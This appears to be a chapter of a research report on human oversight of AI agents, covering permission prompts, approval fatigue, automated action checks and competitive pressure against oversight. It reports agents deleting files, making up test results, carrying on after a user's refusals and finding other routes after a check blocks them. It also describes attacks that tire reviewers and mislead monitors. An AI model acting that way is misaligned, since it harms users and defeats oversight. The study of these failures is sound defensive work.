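In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause. Even on shorter tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful ones over the previous six months.

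The intern has since become more independent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title, estimates that between March and October the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them. Monitoring consists mostly of watching for problems, with a fairly clear idea of what they look like. Noticing one's own mistakes seems to be harder. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears finished can need substantial correction by a person.

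In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the benchmark horizons are extrapolated. It is still believable that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its paid testers take longer than a company's own staff would because they lack the staff's background.

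Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The company rates its own work, and it's unclear whether "leads" means that the model plans a project, keeps it going or does both for a person who chose the aim. METR has provided a partial outside check on the broader claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to human researchers using models as assistants. People remained in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Outsiders can't easily test these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found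 most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

OpenAI's September post also contains a rare record of how researchers respond when their company restricts their work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power researchers used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 per cent. They increased the amount they used for other models by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction achieved OpenAI's aim, which concerned one model and its risks, but it barely reduced the total amount of such work because the researchers still had their goals and pursued them with other models.

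## What happens when a person is asked to approve

OpenAI's limits on Astra applied to a whole research organisation. The usual limit on an agent is the permission prompt, which is smaller in scope and comes up far more often. It is a short message with buttons to allow or deny an action the agent proposes, and it protects the user only if she denies the right actions.

### One request

Suppose the bicycle shop owner asks her agent to send her accountant the month's sales totals, and adds that nothing about individual customers should leave the shop. Ten minutes later, while she is serving a customer, the agent requests her approval to email the accountant a file called sales.csv.

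The prompt gives the action, the file and the recipient, and all three look fine. But the agent may have built the file earlier from the full order list, including names and addresses, and then sending it would break the one rule she gave. To find out, she would have to open the file or read back through the agent's work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a similar case, in which instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead an agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file for an auditor. They call this a cumulative authorization failure, because each step is allowed but together the steps do what the user has forbidden.

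Other prompts are hard to judge because they show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that someone who allows "python3 setup.py" has allowed whatever is inside that script. The researchers reviewed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

The owner will probably look at the request for a few seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with a conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a simulated day in which people who had to decide on all 18 actions spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds each. Neither group had a customer waiting, so an owner who does may take less time.

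A person asked to approve an action will probably click "allow". Hossain's volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests they saw with the conventional prompt. Half of their requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a real user would meet, which should have made them suspicious. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

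A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without checking them. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent. To find out whether people check, someone has to slip in a command that should be refused and count how many people refuse it.

### Older findings about people who supervise machines

There were good reasons to expect that most people would miss it. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A related one is anchoring, where people agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. With a permission prompt, the agent's proposal always comes first.

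In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. Those moments are also rare, and people are poor at watching for rare events. A user who has allowed two hundred harmless commands has learned, correctly, that the answer is nearly always yes. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted computer consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

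Shortage of time has a similar effect even on experts doing their own job with no machine involved. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these findings to AI agents and argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They point out that the user's two roles conflict, because she wants the work finished but is also supposed to stop it when something is wrong. Repeated requests then produce approval fatigue, in which she gradually stops paying attention to what she approves.

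They also describe a possible feedback loop, like the one that rewards flattery. Companies often treat approval as a sign that an agent did well, but a tired user approves whatever reads fluently. Training on her approvals would therefore favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat them as a preference for the future.

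One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a result to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't learn the harder one. Much of their evidence also comes from other kinds of automation, chatbots, or developers' own accounts. Their claim that people lose skill over months of supervising agents therefore has less support than the claim that attention falls within a session.

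### The planted command

Anthropic published the largest test so far in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then tried the same commands on auto mode, the automated check it was preparing to offer in place of these prompts.

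| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the two totals for refusing and blocking, and the 800 and the 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction.)

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop is a difference between testers who saw it early and others who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command, and some of the drop may be due to differences between the testers or their sessions.

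Fatigue can't explain most of this failure, because about five in six testers let the command through even near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or not cared what happened in a test environment. On these figures, a product that eliminated fatigue would raise the share of testers who stopped the command only to about 17 per cent.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. Anthropic also reports in the same post that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The design was simple and the gap is very large, so the direction of the result is probably right, but someone with no commercial interest needs to repeat the experiment to check the exact figures.

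The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted everything, whereas the shop owner would lose her website. They were presumably paid to get through the session, and may have assumed that somebody had made the test environment safe. Real users may well do better than 13.6 per cent for these reasons. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, whereas real users have other work on their minds and may have clicked "allow" thousands of times before. Real mistakes are also seldom so clearly dangerous, which makes them harder for both people and the check to catch.

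Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

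Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, and suggests that users examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants. But users can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, and plans probably deserve rejection more often than individual requests do. Nobody planted a harmful step in the plans, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many harmful plans people catch.

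### Why asking more can catch less

*Flow-by-Flow* gives a condition for careful review: the number of things to review, multiplied by the time each one needs, must not exceed the time the reviewers have. If the shop owner's agent takes 200 actions a day and each needs 33 seconds, which is what Hossain's volunteers took with the clearest display tested, she needs nearly two hours. If she has only twenty minutes, she can review about 36 actions properly or rush through all 200.

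The same point holds for attention. Suppose that one of the 200 actions is harmful, and that the runtime ranks the actions by risk and asks her about the n riskiest. Let g(n) be the chance that the harmful action is among those she sees, and c(n) the chance that she refuses it if she does see it. The chance that she stops it is then

S(n) = g(n) × c(n).

Asking the person to approve more actions raises g, the share of harmful actions she is asked about. If her attention fades as the questions increase, it also lowers c, the chance that she catches a harmful action when asked. Extra questions make her safer as long as g rises by a larger proportion than c falls. Beyond that point, they make her less safe.

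As an example with invented numbers, let g(n) = 1 − e^(−n/20), so the twenty riskiest-looking actions include the harmful one about 63 per cent of the time. Let c(n) = 0.8 × e^(−n/50), so her chance starts at 80 per cent and falls by nearly two-thirds with every fifty prompts.

| Prompts per day | Harmful action is among them | She refuses it if asked | She stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 65% | 26% |
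| 25 | 71% | 49% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 29% | 27% |
| 100 | 99% | 11% | 11% |
| 200 | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

For curves of this shape, the best number is 20 × ln(1 + 50/20), or about 25. If the agent asks about everything, she sees every harmful action and approves nearly all of them.

The result depends heavily on how good the ranking is. If the runtime picked its questions at random, the best number of questions would be 50, and she would stop the harmful action only about 7 per cent of the time. The result also depends on fatigue. If her attention faded ten times more slowly, the best number would be about 65 and she would stop the action about two-thirds of the time. She would still stop it 54 per cent of the time if asked about all 200. If her attention didn't fade at all, the agent should ask about everything, provided she had the time.

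Two months before Anthropic's experiment, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reached a similar result by simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model score their risk. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best result comes when the guard sends the reviewer 64 per cent of the actions. In that case 42 per cent of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 57 per cent when the guard sends everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send is 72 per cent, and 22 per cent of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 39 per cent when the guard sends everything.

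Turan stresses that this follows from his assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about people. He also admits that it is optimistic to assume a reviewer who starts out perfect, and the 17 per cent among Anthropic's testers suggests how optimistic. But the simulation does show a danger that an average hides, which is that an attacker can tire the reviewer by placing one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard asks about 88 per cent of routine actions, fifty harmless ones give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success, but when it asks about 26 per cent, the attack doesn't begin to work until there are about a hundred.

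Turan also had difficulty deciding which actions were dangerous. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the reviewers agreed only moderately. One called 87 of the actions safe, while another called only 45 safe. Any ranking by risk therefore reflects somebody's idea of risk, which should ideally be the user's.

One experiment with real people showed no sign that harmless prompts wear people down. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, some participants decided on all 18 actions, while for others a model allowed the harmless-looking ones and asked about only ten. Both groups decided on all seven actions that went beyond the day's goals. If the extra prompts had worn people down, the group asked about all 18 should have refused fewer of the seven, but it refused 60 per cent and the other group refused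 54 per cent. Eighteen prompts in a session of about eleven minutes are probably too few for fatigue to matter. Time spent working may also tire people more than the number of questions does, in which case removing questions helps less than the formula suggests.

### Fewer prompts and clearer ones

One remedy is to ask the person about larger decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that an agent could confirm the goal and scope before it starts, let low-risk actions proceed, and then ask only about risky ones. This should reduce fatigue and focus the questions on what the user knows best. The shop owner can't assess a change to her website's code, but she can say whether she wants a discount on inner tubes.

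Approving a large decision doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Developers who rely on the plan in this way would not notice if the agent departed from it. In the extreme case, the person checks only once, at the end, which *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found to be the dominant practice among agents at the time. A check at the end comes too late to stop an agent from sending customers' addresses to the accountant.

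Another way to ask less is to let users set rules in advance. In the simulated-day experiment, some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they saw, against 40 per cent for people who had no rules and were asked about every action. Overall, they blocked the least of the three groups. The comparison of approval rates is exploratory, and it's unclear why they were more lenient. But all three groups reported a high sense of control, so users wouldn't have noticed the leniency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about organisations, where review can become a reflex long before anything goes wrong.

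There is better evidence for showing people the effect of an action. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of help with the same kinds of request.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
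| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the owner would read her own instruction, word for word, and then a sentence such as "The attachment was built from the customer list". Most of the improvement came from providing the facts, however they were arranged. The further gain from arranging them could be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. The arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on several earlier steps, which is when she needs it most. Software produces the sentence, so a user who trusts a wrong one is again showing automation bias.

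The full display is clearer but takes twice as long to review as the plain one. In half an hour, a reviewer could answer about 110 plain prompts or 54 full ones. Ignoring fatigue, and assuming each prompt is equally likely to be harmful, she would catch about a fifth more harmful actions with the plain prompts because she would review about twice as many. The full display is therefore worth using mainly for the few requests that the runtime has already flagged as suspicious.

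Mitchell and colleagues propose making the user think before she answers. She might write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as which assumption her approval rests on. This is a sensible response to anchoring, but they note that people may dislike such systems. A user asked fifty times a day will also soon type "looks fine" each time, so this method, like the full display, suits rare and serious decisions.

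They would also test reviewers by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, and give a break or retraining to anyone who misses them. An office could do this, though the authors warn that it amounts to surveillance of the reviewers. They also recommend that the person who approves an action not be the one who benefits from it. The bicycle shop owner can't follow this advice because she owns the shop and works there alone.

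Of the possible remedies, making mistakes reversible requires the least attention. If the website keeps every earlier version, the owner doesn't need to approve edits, because she can undo a bad one when she notices it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends this for code and for other actions, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Emails and payments can't be undone, so they are worth interrupting her for.

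### A machine in the approver's place

Anthropic's auto mode removes most requests for the user's approval. Ordinary edits within the project proceed without review, and a second model checks riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, since these might lead it to approve a bad action. A quick filter flags doubtful actions, and the model then reasons about those at more length.

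In Anthropic's March tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since improved the check, partly with attacks that an outside firm, Apollo Research, designed for the purpose.

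When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way, and the user finds out only if the agent asks her, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps a mistaken block from holding up the work. But the agent also looks for another way to the same end after a correct block, so the check has to be right each time.

Keeping the person alongside the check would have added little in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Hossain and colleagues suggest instead that software should block what it can recognise and send a person only the uncertain cases, with a note of what evidence is missing. In their own tests, which involved no human reviewers, such a check cut the share of malicious runs that ended in harm from 43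 to 5 per cent for one agent. With the check in place, the agent no longer completed 4 of the 104 harmless tasks it had completed without it.

The result is hard to call human approval. Anthropic's user documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes the second model as one that "reviews actions instead of you". The user has approved a way of making decisions, but nobody has approved the particular action. The best argument on the other side is that the check is meant to apply the user's own instructions, much as a bank pays a standing order without calling the customer each month. But a standing order specifies the payee and the amount, while the check has to infer from a conversation what the user would agree to, which is the task it does worst.

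Machine review may still be an improvement on the human review it replaces. A reviewer who refuses one dangerous command in twenty constrains the agent very little, so by Carlsmith's reasoning it hardly matters if a machine takes over. Replacing a careful reviewer would matter more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review them much better than its testers did.

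Approval also gives the user a chance to change her mind about the work, which the automated check can't do. Anthropic designed that check to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A discount on inner tubes that loses money is none of these, so the check would let it through. In week one the owner would have had to click "allow" on the new price, and she might have noticed the loss because she knows what an inner tube costs her.

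## How much freedom users give coding and computer-use agents

The owner could have noticed the price of inner tubes only if she had left her agent in a setting that makes it ask for approval. Most agent products let users choose how often the agent asks, and many users choose to be asked less often as they get used to the product. Anthropic has published detailed figures on these choices for Claude Code.

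### The settings

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, describes what the agent may do in each setting. The four main settings each leave the user a different job.

| Setting | What the agent does without asking | What the bicycle shop owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time (manual mode) | Reads files and runs commands that change nothing | Judge most edits, commands and connections to the internet |
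| Allow-rules | The same, plus any command that matches a pattern she has approved | Foresee what each pattern will let through, and judge the rest |
| Automated check (auto mode) | Edits the project's files, and takes riskier actions if a second model passes them | State her limits clearly, and step in when the check keeps blocking something |
| No check (bypass mode) | Almost everything | Watch the work or inspect the results, and keep backups |

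Two further modes lie between these. In one, the agent can edit the project's files freely but must still ask before running most other commands. In the other, it must write a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. Users seem to examine plans more closely than single requests, but the first option on the plan-approval menu normally also switches the agent to auto mode, which removes most later requests.

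Allow-rules are the easiest setting to misjudge because a rule matches the wording of a command, while any harm comes from what the command does. Suppose the owner gets tired of approving small Python programs and allows every command that begins with "python". She probably means to let the agent run tests, but she has also allowed any Python program it might write, including one that deletes her order records.

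Users can also write rules that forbid actions, and in Claude Code these apply even in bypass mode. The owner could forbid the agent to edit the files that handle payments. Such rules have gaps in many products, because a rule on the agent's own editing tool may not cover a typed command that changes the same file. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, this gap was a factor in 77 of the 290 public reports.

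Auto mode depends less on rules and more on what the user has typed. If the owner writes "don't change prices until I've looked", the check blocks price changes until she lifts the limit. But the check rereads that limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when a long conversation is shortened to fit what the model can take in. If the check blocks a deletion, she has to name what the agent may delete, because general permission to delete things won't clear the block.

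Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them. An owner who switches to auto mode to avoid tedious requests may therefore miss a question she would have wanted, such as whether "raise sales" means orders or profit.

### How use has changed

In the February 2026 study that measured turn lengths, Anthropic also compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

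Some of this difference may have existed from the start. The study covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses a coding agent that much is probably a professional programmer, and may have wanted fewer requests all along. At the time, the product also asked about every action by default, so some beginners may not yet have found the setting to change this.

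Anthropic found that by June, 49.5 per cent of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written an allow-rule for shell commands, typed instructions that a computer carries out directly. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

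Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allowed any shell command, and "another 43%" allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It's unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

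OpenAI engineers who work on Codex, the company's coding agent, found the same habit among their colleagues. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of the agent with no checks. These users understood the software better than almost anyone, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for such rules.

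The February and June figures don't form a trend, because the February figures count sessions by the user's experience and the June figures mostly count users who had done something at least once. The 62 per cent includes a person who clicked "don't ask again" once in March, even if she read every other request. Anthropic also chose the June figures to support a change to its product.

### Automated checking becomes the default

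That change made auto mode the default. When Anthropic first released auto mode in March 2026, developers had to enable it with a special command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would do the same the following week. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for Claude Code in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor.

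Claude still starts in manual mode for organisations that have set it up for American health-privacy rules, and in runs that a script launches with nobody present. In these unattended runs, the agent can't take any action that needs approval unless somebody has approved it in advance. The owner's nightly scheduled run might be one of these, in which case she would have to turn on auto mode herself.

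The new default has uneven effects on people who had already loosened their settings. Someone with a broad rule for Python gains some protection, because auto mode suspends such rules while it is on. Someone who had made bypass mode the default keeps it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch.

The users with the least protection are therefore the least likely to get the default. In companies, administrators can choose the setting for everyone. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of requests that they were starting to bypass checks altogether. The automated check has since blocked at least one action in about a tenth of Gusto's sessions.

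OpenAI took a similar step in April but left users to turn it on. Until then, a Codex user could choose between a default mode, which asked whenever the agent needed to leave its sandbox, and a full-access mode, which enforced no limits on the user's machine. The new mode sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the second agent instead of to the user, and it approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the first agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

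The reviewing agent approves about 99 per cent of what it sees, but, as with people, a high approval rate doesn't show whether it is careful. Artificial test cases give better evidence, and in these it refused 90.3 per cent of the actions in which an agent did more than the user wanted. OpenAI warns that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a bad request look harmless.

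Both companies' changes make it harder to tell what users want. In February, users on auto-approve had chosen it. New Claude Code users who change no settings now start with roughly the arrangement that the bicycle shop owner reached in week six, but they haven't yet learned what the agent gets wrong.

### Dropping oversight or changing its form

Anthropic interprets the February figures favourably, arguing that new users seldom need to interrupt because they check every action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. Alternatively, experienced users may have mostly stopped checking.

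The interruption figures are weaker evidence for Anthropic's view than they seem. The company points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The two rates are also group averages, so they would be the same if half the experienced users ran the agent unwatched and the others interrupted it often. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with stopping a harmful action. A user who interrupts in 9 per cent of turns is clearly paying attention to the work but may not be looking for side effects.

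Practitioners' accounts support both readings. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several ways of overseeing an agent.

| How respondents oversee an agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works | 69.2% |
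| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

The shares who interrupt the agent and who let it run add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 9 per cent of respondents do both. This makes sense if people adjust to the task. About 70 per cent pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 32 per cent pay less once the agent has been reliable for a while. Time also matters. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something would test whether the code worked and release it without reading it.

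Respondents were similarly selective about requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default, but 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a user who approves nearly everything could still catch the worst actions. But the survey relies on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

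Monitoring also requires the user to see what is going wrong. About 63 per cent of the survey's respondents doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. The reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest these doubts are reasonable. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened, and in another 11 per cent it gave a false account, for example by making up test results. In both groups, a user relying on the agent's messages would not have learned what had gone wrong.

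Those reports also show how little time a user may have to step in. The researchers collected them from public sources, mostly complaints on software projects' websites, between February 2024 and March 2026. They counted 207 cases with confirmed damage or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of these, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. One agent that tried to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's whole home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

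Where the reports showed when the user found out, 83 per cent had noticed the harm at once. But where they showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent of cases involved a permanent loss and another 29 per cent took a lot of work to repair. Monitoring is a good defence against an agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach, but a poor one against a deletion, which finishes before the user can stop it.

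Auto-approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 per cent. That is close to the share of sessions in which Claude Code users were auto-approving, so the reports don't show that the setting makes an accident more likely. They don't show that it is safe either, because people complain publicly about only some accidents and may not mention which setting they used. The reports also cover 13 products, while the usage figures cover one.

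The best-supported conclusion is that experienced users shift from approving an agent's work to monitoring it, because they want the result, but largely stop overseeing its side effects. To close that gap, the researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents found and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Users who don't watch the agent can still reject its changes, but they can't take back a password it has already leaked, so YoloFS still prompts them before the agent reads sensitive files.

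### Other products and other kinds of work

The figures on how customers set their agents' permissions come from one company, Anthropic. OpenAI's figures describe its own staff, who aren't typical users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the default settings of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to those of rival products but doesn't measure how many people change them.

| Product | Changing a file in the project | Changing a file elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
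|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (before August 2026) | Asks | Asks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex | Goes ahead | Refuses | On, but can offer to run a failed command outside it |
| Cursor | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | On, but can offer to run a failed command outside it |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Refuses | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Copilot in VS Code (Microsoft) | Asks | Refuses | Off unless the user turns it on |

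The middle columns cover only the agents' built-in editing tools. Default settings differ so much that the same behaviour can mean different things. A Cursor user who never changes the settings gives the agent more freedom over files than a Claude Code user did in manual mode. Strict settings can also backfire if users turn them off to get a task done. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

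Less is known about agents that work outside coding. In 2025, Yang and colleagues analysed usage data from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a web browser with an agent. According to Anthropic's summary, they found that people mostly used the agent for productivity and learning. This describes what people hand over, not how closely they supervise the agent.

Anthropic has some indirect evidence from a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies build on its models. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up a few per cent at most. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

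People were less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex ones. These shares are probably too high, because a Claude model classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't group the actions into sessions, so it can't say how often these agents' users auto-approve actions.

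Companies have been slower to automate some approvals when an agent uses the programs on a computer's screen as a person would. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user still has to approve the agent's use of an app in Codex, while the second agent can approve a visit to a new website.

Users may be more cautious here too. In the practitioner survey, 59 per cent would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, and 62 per cent would never give it sensitive data. An agent can't do much office work without such access. The sales plan for the bicycle shop, for example, required the owner's inbox. As agents spread from code to correspondence, many people will either refuse to use them or give up limits they now describe as absolute.

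Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in work where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Software is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. The shop owner can test a new product page the same way, but she may not learn that an email to her landlord was a mistake until he replies.

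## Why competition pushes people out of decisions

People often switch off permission requests because they are tedious. Businesses have another reason, which is that a rival whose agent doesn't wait for approval can work faster and charge less. The bicycle shop owner may be happy to approve price changes each morning until the shop across town gets an agent that changes its prices overnight.

### A limit on speed

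Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a person's decisions take up a share h of it. A model does the rest and becomes s times as fast, while the person takes as long as before. The job now takes

h + (1 − h)/s.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the model speeds up, but the first stays the same. The job can therefore never go more than 1/h times as fast as originally. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the person's decisions took a fifth of the original time (h = 0.2), the limit is 5 times the original speed. If they took a fiftieth (h = 0.02), the limit is 50 times.

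If the model also takes over the decisions, and makes them s times as fast as the person did, the whole job takes only 1/s. Dividing the time with the person by the time without them gives the gain from removing them:

1 + h(s − 1).

This has no upper limit, because it grows in proportion to the model's speed.

| Speed of the model | h = 0.2: speed of the job with the person | h = 0.2: further gain from removing them | h = 0.02: speed of the job with the person | h = 0.02: further gain from removing them |
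|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 1.02 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 2.8 times | 8.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 21 times | 34 times | 3.0 times |
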